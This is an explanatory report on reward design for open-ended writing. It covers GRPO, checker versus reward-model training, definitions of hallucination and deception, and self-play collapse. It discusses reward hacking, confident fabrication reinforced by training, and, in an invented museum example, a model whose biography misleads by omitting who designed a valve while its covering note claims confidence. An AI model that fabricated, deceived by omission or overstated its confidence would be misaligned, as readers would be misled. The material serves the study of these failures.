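# Reward design for open-ended generation when hallucination and deception cannot be checked against a known answer

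## How models are trained by reward, and what it means to have no answer to check against

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a learned probability distribution. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of human writing. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained, viewed as a rule for producing outputs, is called the policy. Reward design means deciding what the score should depend on.

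Checking an answer is fairly easy for a sum or a computer program, because someone can write down the right answer or run the program. Most writing is harder to check. A summary, a piece of advice or a biography has many acceptable versions, and it may be hard or impossible to find out whether one contains an invented fact or gives the reader a false impression. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) calls a behaviour open-ended when a query allows many satisfactory answers and there is no easy, automatic way to validate one.

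### From scores to a changed model

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the leading algorithms for this kind of training, needs little machinery. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward r. The algorithm then works out how far each answer stands above or below its group:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation (how widely the rewards spread), ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and A is the answer's advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the answer if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative. The change is proportional to A, up to a cap on each update.

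Suppose the policy answers an arithmetic question four times and the answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If only the first answer had been right, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer would get an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one.

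If all four answers score 0, each score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all four score 1. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this collapse in 28–45% of training batches when they trained models of five sizes on mathematics. Across 245 training runs, the rate of collapse early in training accounted for about 62% of the variation in final accuracy.

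A group is useless for training when all its attempts score alike, and this happens most on hard tasks. If the policy succeeds with probability p, all G independent attempts in a group score alike with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training for long tasks, reports that when the policy solves a task one time in a hundred, about 85% of groups of 16 are useless, as are about 53% of groups of 64.

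The formula treats rewards the same way regardless of their source or reliability. This matters for essays, though hardly at all when a calculator does the scoring. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. So if all four essays contain invented claims, the algorithm still reinforces the one with the highest score. Every token in an essay also shares the same advantage, so a false sentence in an otherwise good essay becomes more likely along with the rest.

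Dividing by σ can also magnify small differences between scores. If four essays score 7.1, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.2, the last receives +1.73 (ignoring ε), the same as the lone right answer above. A tenth of a point from a fallible judge may be noise, yet the formula gives it as much weight as the difference between right and wrong. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division by σ. According to the textbook, the drawback is that a rare success on a hard question then counts for less.

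### Where the reward comes from

The cleanest source of reward is a checker, a program that reliably decides whether an answer is correct. Training on a checker's output is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, introduced the name. Its method keeps the existing training objective but replaces the learned scorer with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way on mathematics and code, with a reward of 1 or 0.

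This kind of checker can be exact because it does not assess nearly all of the response, only a small part. For mathematics, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to 1 if the final answer extracted from the response matches a reference answer and 0 if it does not. The working does not affect the reward. An essay has no final answer to extract. A program can confirm that an essay keeps to a word limit and includes a required phrase, and *Tulu 3* uses checkable instructions of this sort, but these tests cover very little of what makes an essay good or true.

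Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with a reward model. People compare responses, developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and that model then scores each whole response without any reference answer. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the KL term measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. Yin and colleagues apply both kinds of reward to the same base models, and find that what a model learns under a checker carries over to open-ended conversation only in part.

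Ideally, as Prasad and colleagues describe it, a human labeller would investigate every response and report on it. That is too expensive, so a reward model predicts the labeller's verdict instead. But many different scoring rules can fit a limited set of comparisons, and training may produce the wrong one. The policy can then engage in reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A simpler problem is that if the people making the comparisons could not tell an invented date from a real one, their preferences contain little information about dates, however many preferences the developers collect.

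In self-play, models generate the tasks as well as attempt them. In the asymmetric form, which *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) traces to work on robotic manipulation, a proposer sets a task and a solver tries to do it. The solver earns a reward for succeeding, and the proposer earns one when the solver fails. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual version for language models. The solver makes k attempts, a checker marks each one 0 or 1, and the share of successes is the solve rate s. A common reward for the proposer is 1 − s when s is strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise, so the proposer gains nothing by setting impossible tasks. Four attempts marked 1, 0, 0, 1 would earn it 0.5. One model can play both parts, as in *Absolute Zero* (2025), which needs no outside data.

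Self-play does need an environment, though, and in *Absolute Zero* that environment executes code. *CompassPlay* relies on a Python interpreter and on Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. This form of self-play produces an endless supply of questions, and a checker marks the answers. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) note that existing methods require answers that a rule can check, and they try to extend self-play to tasks without such answers.

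### Hallucination, lying and deception

Researchers have several names for the faults that a reward for writing should penalise, and they use "hallucination" the least consistently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers in machine translation first used the word for output unrelated to the source text. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any passage that the input document does not support, even a true one. Once models were answering questions without a source document, the word came to mean fluent content that is false about the world.

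A statement can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates the founding of Google to 2001, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct about the world but unfaithful to the source. Liu and colleagues use a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, followed by a question about where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not.

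Their remedy is to require whoever runs the test to name a reference world (a document, a database, the real world) and say which source takes precedence in a conflict. Every claim in the output is then true, false or unknown relative to that world, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. This definition is clear, but it doesn't count unknown claims as hallucinations. A reader of factual prose can reasonably object to a confident but unsupported assertion, even if it happens to be right. The broader sense is more useful here: a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in the world or in the supplied source.

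Unlike any of this, lying depends on what the speaker believes. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and he believes this but it is false, he has made an honest mistake and has not lied. A lie can also happen to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that the man is somewhere else, and the comrade turns out to be there.

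Philosophers dispute whether a lie requires an intention to deceive, but both sides take it to be an assertion that contradicts what the speaker believes. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards governing what AI systems assert, leaves belief out of its definition because of doubts that anyone could ascribe beliefs to the systems of the day. It defines an AI lie as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth.

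Deception is leading someone to a false belief, which a true statement or even silence can do. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She had a date with him the night before, but she replies that he has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but it leads John to believe that she hasn't seen Valentino.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception by language models as any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. The definition does not require intent, though many philosophers do. The paper distinguishes fabrication, omission, and technically true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Of the 50 benchmarks it surveyed, all tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and three touched on misleading framing.

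The matching virtues are truthfulness and honesty. *Truthful AI* calls a system truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. A system that states nothing meets both definitions, so a reward has to favor informative answers as well as accurate ones. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that saying what one believes is not enough for honesty, and proposes a more demanding definition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) keeps the simple definition and proves that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and in a good enough position to guess the answer. There is no such guarantee when the model has little to go on.

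### Four ways to lack an answer

In an invented example, a small museum asks a model for a two-page biography of Wilfred Garside, a waterworks engineer whom no encyclopedia covers. The museum supplies a folder containing the waterworks' staff list, the first page of a 1904 patent for a sluice valve, and a letter in which Garside credits the valve's design to his assistant, Agnes Pell. The model sends the curator a covering note and a fluent draft that never mentions Pell.

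| Sentence | Is there an answer to check against? |
|---|---|
| "Garside joined the waterworks in 1893." | Yes: the staff list in the folder |
| "He had served his apprenticeship with a pump maker in Salford." | Yes, at high cost: registers in a distant archive |
| "He resigned in 1911 after a quarrel with the chairman." | The staff list confirms the year; a fact about the quarrel exists, but no available judge knows it |
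| "The pumping station at Mill Lane is his most graceful building." | No: this is a matter of taste |
| "The 1904 patent for the valve bears Garside's name alone." | The patent confirms the words; whether the model meant to hide Pell's part is a fact about the model |
| "I am confident of every date above." (covering note) | The dates have answers; whether the model is confident is a fact about the model |

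Only the first sentence resembles a mathematics problem. People say all the others have "no ground truth" (no correct answer established independently of the model and its judge), but they mean four different things by the phrase.

Someone could check the apprenticeship by travelling to the archive and reading the registers, but that would take time and money. Prasad and colleagues treat hallucination largely as a problem of this kind. A judge has to find the claims in a text and search for evidence on each, so longer lists of claims take more time and money to check. A two-page biography may contain dozens of claims, and training may require thousands of drafts.

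A quarrel either happened or it did not, but if no surviving document records it, no amount of money can establish which. *Truthful AI* addresses the same difficulty in setting standards for AI speech. People who enforce a standard often do not know what is false, so the standard has to target statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. Even a statement that is probably true can fail if its wording suggests much more confidence than is warranted.

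During training, a judge without evidence can judge a claim only by its plausibility. A quarrel with the chairman is plausible, and it makes better reading than "he resigned in 1911". If the draft with the quarrel outscores three drafts without it, GRPO makes the model more likely to include the quarrel. The model need not be lying, and if it takes the quarrel to be real, it is in George's position.

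Whether a claim can be checked depends partly on what the judge can look up. A judge model with no search tool and no access to the archive can check neither the apprenticeship in Salford nor the quarrel with the chairman. If the chairman's letters were found, the quarrel could be checked by a judge that could read them, though it would take a lot of work.

More evidence would not help with the pumping station, because visitors' preferences are all that anyone could consult. A reward model that predicts those preferences is therefore measuring roughly the right thing. Problems start when the same score is used to judge both how gracefully Mill Lane is described and whether the claim about 1911 is true, because a reader's liking for a sentence is evidence of its grace but hardly any evidence of its truth.

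The patent sentence is true and the folder supports it, so it would pass any fact-check. A visitor reading it will still conclude that Garside designed the valve, because the draft leaves out the letter. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, a model that regularly writes like this is deceptive, whatever the cause. Under the traditional definition, it depends on whether the model overlooked the letter or left it out deliberately. The covering note raises a similar question about confidence.

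*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that honesty is operationally undefined where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. Some tests address this by first asking the model a neutral question, to establish that it knows the fact it later denies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this with customer-service agents to avoid mistaking ignorance for lying. For the biography, the curator could ask the model in a separate conversation who designed the valve. If it answered "Agnes Pell", she could rule out ignorance of the letter, but she would still not know why the draft leaves Pell out.

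## Why training on checkable answers carries over only partly to open-ended writing

Training a model on mathematics problems with answer keys improves its prose, but less than it improves its mathematics. Developers therefore still need a separate reward for open-ended tasks such as writing biographies. The improvement in prose is hard to measure because developers usually pair mathematics prompts with a checker and chat prompts with a reward model, so comparing the two resulting models does not show whether the prompts or the reward made the difference.

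### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

In their main experiments, Yin and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. They drew 5,000 prompts from each of three pools. The mathematics pool has competition problems. The web pool has questions from many subjects, mostly scientific and technical, with reference answers. The chat pool has ordinary requests without reference answers, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project.

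The reward came from either a checker or a reward model, and every run used PPO. PPO resembles GRPO, but it compares each response's reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average.

The trained models were then tested on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and two collections of open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). On the open-ended tests, a judge model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score reflects how often the judge prefers the trained model's response. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length, so a model can't raise its score just by writing more. All figures are percentages.

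| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
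| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The trained models all scored about the same on MATH500. Training on chat with a reward model gave 79.2, against 79.8 for training on mathematics with a checker, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already encode something about correctness. Training with the checker still did better on the hardest contest problems, from the AIME, scoring 14.3 against 11.7.

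AlpacaEval scores varied with both the reward and the prompts. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on mathematics prompts and 12.7 on web prompts. Two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reader would care about, so the reward model has little basis for scoring one above the other. When the reward model was used throughout, the score rose from 34.3 to 61.2 as the prompts became more open-ended.

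Yin and colleagues tested whether 5,000 checkable prompts were too few by evaluating General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with the same checker on 230,000 web prompts. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, no better than the runs with 5,000 prompts, while training on only 1,000 chat prompts with the reward model gave 34.8. The comparison is rough because General-Reasoner's training differed in other ways too, but it gives no sign that more checkable questions would close the gap.

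The order of training also matters. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained model further on mathematics with a checker, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, though its Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

Training with a checker does help with open-ended requests. It raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9 and more than doubled the Arena-Hard score. Some of that gain probably came from the model learning to stop once it had answered. A quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard responses ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with only 3% after checker training on mathematics.

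A run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, supports this reading. Training on mathematics with a checker raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 35.1. But its mathematics score also improved by only about three points, so the whole recipe may have worked less well on that model.

The gap between checker and reward model reappeared at eight billion parameters (35.6 against 63.6 on AlpacaEval). It also remained under a stricter judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which lowered the smaller model's two scores to 8.9 and 21.9. All of these models are small by current standards and answered single requests without extended reasoning. It is unknown whether a leading model would get the same scores.

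Both open-ended tests measure which response a judge prefers, which is a more serious limitation for a reader concerned about made-up facts. The reward model also predicts preferences, so training on it trains the model for what the tests measure. Nobody checked the winning responses for made-up facts, so the score of 61.2 is very little evidence that the model learned to write truthfully.

### What a checker leaves unmarked

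The transfer is probably partial because a checker grades so little of the response. Suppose the museum with the Garside biography wrote a program that compares the two years in each draft with the staff list and awards 1 if both match. The model writes four drafts, and all give 1893 and 1911. One invents the quarrel with the chairman, another credits Agnes Pell with the valve, a third leaves her out, and the last is dull but sound. All four score 1, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about invention, omission or tone.

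If the sound draft gets a year wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which give the other three drafts an advantage of about +0.58 each and the sound one −1.73. Training then makes both the invented quarrel and the omission of Pell more likely, because they appeared alongside correct dates. Over many prompts these accidents may average out, but only if invention and accurate dates are unrelated, and even then training does not discourage invention.

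In mathematics, checking only the final answer still gives some protection against false steps in the working, because a false step usually leads to a wrong answer. In a biography, almost nothing depends on the quarrel, so the model can delete it or replace it with a bout of pneumonia without changing any checkable fact in the draft. Rewards based on reference texts or lists of criteria are meant to assess more of the response, but they have their own problems.

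### Whether the working becomes reliable

Even in mathematics and puzzles, training on checkable answers does less to make the reasoning sound than one might expect. Yin and colleagues report that reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after checker training on mathematics. But they looked for errors only in responses with wrong answers, so these figures leave out unsound reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

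A more direct test comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. Their first measure concerns whether a model uses its written reasoning at all. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it gave in the original run. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens, and average the difference over every cutting point:

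CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two probabilities differ and equals 0 when they agree. If a model is as sure of its answer before reasoning as after, CIR is close to 0 and the reasoning made no difference.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. The experimenters delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o mini reaches the same answer both times.

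Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with a checker on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. Accuracy generally improved, but the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. On a matrix task, for instance, the model got better at producing the right matrix while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. When trained to answer directly, without reasoning, the model did about as well or better on the tasks where both measures had ended low. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

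One remedy was to show the model a few good worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Another was to add the two measures to the reward, which matched the accuracy of ordinary checker training and also produced reasoning that the model used and an outsider could follow. The problem was therefore in what was rewarded, and the experimenters could correct it because they had a formula for the missing property, whereas no such formula exists for treating Agnes Pell fairly.

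These were small models and mostly artificial puzzles, and neither measure tests for truth. An invented fact can be causally important and can lead an outsider to the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) examines false content more directly. It classifies 200 hallucinated answers to factual questions by hand and traces most of them to incorrect reasoning steps. The paper suggests that the cause is rewarding only the final answer, which is plausible, but a classification of errors can't establish it.

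### How models lost the habit of declining

The clearest evidence that training on checkable answers can increase hallucination comes from questions with no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know.

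A language model created the test problems by damaging solvable ones, for example by deleting a condition or making it ambiguous. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers "beginning with 1" on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. Without the words "beginning with 1", the problem has no unique solution. A model that had gone through the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers, worked through some algebra and answered 37.

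After training, refusals fell in all four models and on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On a set of word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% after it, when it should have declined every time. The training contained no unanswerable problems, so "I don't know" was never rewarded, while a guess occasionally was.

Shi, Zhao and Song then replaced 10% of the training problems with damaged ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. The same model now declined 85% of the word problems. It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, up from 9% after standard training. Its accuracy on solvable mathematics fell from 90% to 85% on an easy set and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 contest problems. The smallest model barely changed with 10% damaged problems and needed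 30% or more.

All the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model could have matched the 99% result on factual questions by learning to decline anything that resembled general knowledge. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for the researchers' interpretation that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The remedy also depends on knowing which questions have no answer. The researchers knew because they had altered the problems themselves to make them unanswerable, yet when they checked a sample by hand, they judged about 13% of the alterations faulty. For the museum's draft, someone would have to know that no record explains Garside's resignation.

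### Comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models

In 2025, a broader dispute arose over whether reasoning models hallucinate more in general, not only on unanswerable questions. These models write out a long chain of thought before answering and are usually trained on checkable problems. DeepSeek reported that its R1 did better than its predecessor on a factual test, while OpenAI reported that its o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1.

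*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, without access to documents. The results depended on the reasoning models' training.

| How the developers trained the reasoning model | Pairs | Change in accuracy | Example (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | Up on both tests in every pair | DeepSeek-V3 to R1: 76.8% to 79.0% |
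| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | Down on TriviaQA in every pair | MiMo-7B: 45.4% to 15.5% |
| Imitation of a stronger model's reasoning only | 5 | Average of the two tests down in every pair | Llama-3.1-8B: 63.2% to 47.2% |

A drop like MiMo's need not mean that the model had forgotten facts or begun to invent them. Yao and colleagues found that models with only reinforcement learning tended to get stuck repeating a flawed line of thought, or to give a final answer that did not match their reasoning. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of the field, argues that training data, rewards and optimisation all differ between the paired models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these factors.

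Accuracy also treats a wrong answer and a refusal alike, so it can rise even as a model hallucinates more. Suppose a model answers 24 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 36. After further training, it gets 28 right and 65 wrong, and declines 7. Its accuracy has improved, but it now makes 25 more false statements.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted unanswered questions separately. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered on their factual test, and R1 left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), and its confidence matched its accuracy better. Its accuracy was modest on the extra questions it attempted.

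Among smaller models, the reasoning model answered more questions but was no more accurate. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same family and size, trained with reinforcement learning, left 63. On the questions both models answered, each was right about 17% of the time. If the reasoning model did no better on the 2,429 additional questions, about 2,000 of its new answers were false.

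A third model in that family, which had only imitated R1's reasoning, left just 76 questions unanswered. So a model can become less likely to decline questions without any reinforcement learning of its own, although this one was copying a model that had undergone a lot of it. Tu and colleagues describe the harm as neither inevitable nor unique to checker training, and these numbers support that view.

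### The figures at the end of 2026

The best current models know far more than the models in those studies, and some decline to answer far more readily. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, contains 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The net score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives no points for refusals, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a version without some questions that had become too easy.

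Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model on the list, answers 79% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 12% of its answers are wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. Fable's rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%, which means that when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%.

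However, a model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer, and one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, even though a model that small can't store much factual knowledge.

Reasoning does not generally make these models hallucinate more, contrary to a worry raised in 2025. Fable's accuracy rises from 77% to 79% between its "High" and "Max" settings, while the implied share of wrong answers stays at 12% or 13%. The rise in accuracy agrees with the finding in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that additional computation within one model increases recall. The separation between answering more questions correctly and declining those a model can't answer has held up much better than the 2025 worry. We can't tell from AA-Omniscience whether checker training causes this separation in the current models, because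 it compares finished products whose developers made different choices about data, rewards and much else.

AA-Omniscience also consists of short questions with known answers, so it is much closer to the checkable sentence about when Garside joined the waterworks than to the rest of his biography. For longer work, Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB, in which a panel of three judges marks each document against a list of criteria. The current version adds a separate check of every document against its sources. If this check finds a material hallucination, the work gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

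## Why self-play needs something outside the model to check against

Self-play's success in games might give a developer without an answer key hope of using it for writing too. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites AlphaZero, which surpassed human players without human labels. In chess, both sides can be copies of one program with the same blind spots, but the rules still determine who won. If both copies misjudge a position, they play on and the result reveals the mistake.

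Computers can check outcomes in programming too. Unit tests run a program on a few chosen inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. Wilf and colleagues used formal verification instead. The proposer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do, and the solver writes a program along with a proof that it does so. If the verification software accepts the proof, the program meets the specification on every permitted input. But the specification itself can omit something important. If it only requires the output to be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

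To test how much the verifier matters, Wilf and colleagues removed it and trained the solver on every program it wrote, right or wrong. The success rate for a single attempt fell from 66% to 32% on their main set of problems, and from 25% to 11% and 16% to 8% on two others. Across all their tests, removing the verifier cut the average score by 36%, while hiding the difficulty of earlier problems from the proposer cut it by only 6%.

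In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) use a Python interpreter as a checker, even though they have no way of testing the model's answers to the problem they want it to solve. They train the model on one hard programming problem at a time by having it practise on related problems that it sets itself. Each practice problem comes with a reference program, which the interpreter runs to get the correct outputs for marking the model's answers. They report a gain of 35 percentage points in accuracy.

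A code interpreter marks answers and also shows whether a task has a definite answer at all. The solver's success rate on the marked answers then shows how hard the task is. If the proposer asks for a two-page biography of Wilfred Garside, the interpreter has nothing to run. In their survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that most self-play studies concern checkable tasks. They argue that in creative work, a proposer with no success rate to go by may swing between trivial prompts and ones too hard to learn from.

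### The loop and its filter

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, took a self-play loop apart to see which piece keeps it stable. The solver's task was to predict what a short Python program prints. One model with four billion parameters played both parts under different prompts, and each round went like this:

1. The proposer writes a program and an input, and states the output it expects.
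2. A Python interpreter runs the program on that input twice.
3. A filter admits the task to the training pool only if the program ran without error and gave the same output both times.
4. The solver takes tasks from the pool and answers each one 16 times, without running the program.
5. The solver earns a reward for each answer, the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, and GRPO updates the model.

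Information from the interpreter can enter through the filter, the solver's reward or the proposer's reward, and Pu and colleagues varied all three. The solver's reward either compared each answer with the interpreter's output or measured agreement among the 16 answers:

R(aᵢ) = (1/n) Σⱼ 1[aᵢ = aⱼ]

Here n is 16, and the bracket equals 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't, so the reward is the share of attempts that gave the same answer. If ten attempts produce 7 and six produce 8, each 7 gets a reward of 0.625 and each 8 gets 0.375, regardless of what the program prints. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29, which makes 7 more likely next time. Once all 16 attempts agree, every advantage is 0, even if the answer is wrong.

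The proposer's reward used either the interpreter's output or the proposer's own claimed output. Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations, first in Python and then in a tiny artificial language whose programs always produce a single whole number. The table gives accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
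| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the filter reached about 0.7, and every run without it fell to almost zero. The third run's 0.67 is the most surprising result, because neither reward used the interpreter. The interpreter only removed bad tasks, yet the solver did nearly as well as one whose answers the interpreter had graded. So the outside check had to make sure that the questions had answers, but it did not have to grade the solver's responses.

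In Python, self-play failed when the interpreter marked the answers but nothing filtered the tasks. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on random ordering, how the computer displays decimals, or side effects. The interpreter's output for such a program is only one of several possible outputs, so matching it teaches the solver little. The tiny language doesn't allow such programs, and the two unfiltered runs there with interpreter-marked answers stayed near the untrained model's score.

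Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their Python results support this, but in the tiny language, whether unfiltered runs held steady or collapsed depended on the solver's reward. An agreement reward worked well behind a strict filter, so the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) goes too far in describing collapse as the default when either the filter or the reward is no longer tied to reality.

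### Why agreement is easiest when there is no answer

Without the filter, the gap between the agreement reward and the solver's real accuracy in Python grew to close to 1.0 within about 200 steps, which means the solver's answers almost always agreed with each other and were almost always wrong. Bad tasks came to earn higher rewards than good ones, so the reward did not limit the damage they did.

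Agreement is harder when a question has a definite answer. To agree on the output of a long calculation, 16 attempts must all get it right or all make the same mistake, and errors can occur at many steps. But if a program prints a set of words, which Python may list in a different order each time it runs, the solver can always use a convention such as alphabetical order. All 16 attempts then match and earn the full reward, although the solver has learned nothing about Python. Questions about Garside's resignation would be just as easy to agree on. Every copy of a model could learn to answer "after a quarrel with the chairman", and no document in the museum's folder would contradict it.

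Pu and colleagues also found that a better-informed proposer can speed up the collapse. With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, accuracy in Python fell faster when the proposer's reward used the interpreter's output than when it used the proposer's own claims. They suggest that the informed proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, so the solver's attempts converge sooner. The experiment does not test this explanation separately, and it is hard to reconcile with their point that ambiguous tasks are the easiest to agree on. The effect is also more on the speed of the collapse than on the final damage. Both Python runs ended near zero, and in the tiny language the run with the informed proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

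Agreement rewards have the same weakness when people supply the questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analysed rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement between its answers, and showed that they all push the model towards what it already prefers. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, rewarding the majority pushes the first answer towards 100%. Accuracy then rises from 60% to 100% if the first answer is right, but falls from 40% to zero if the second is.

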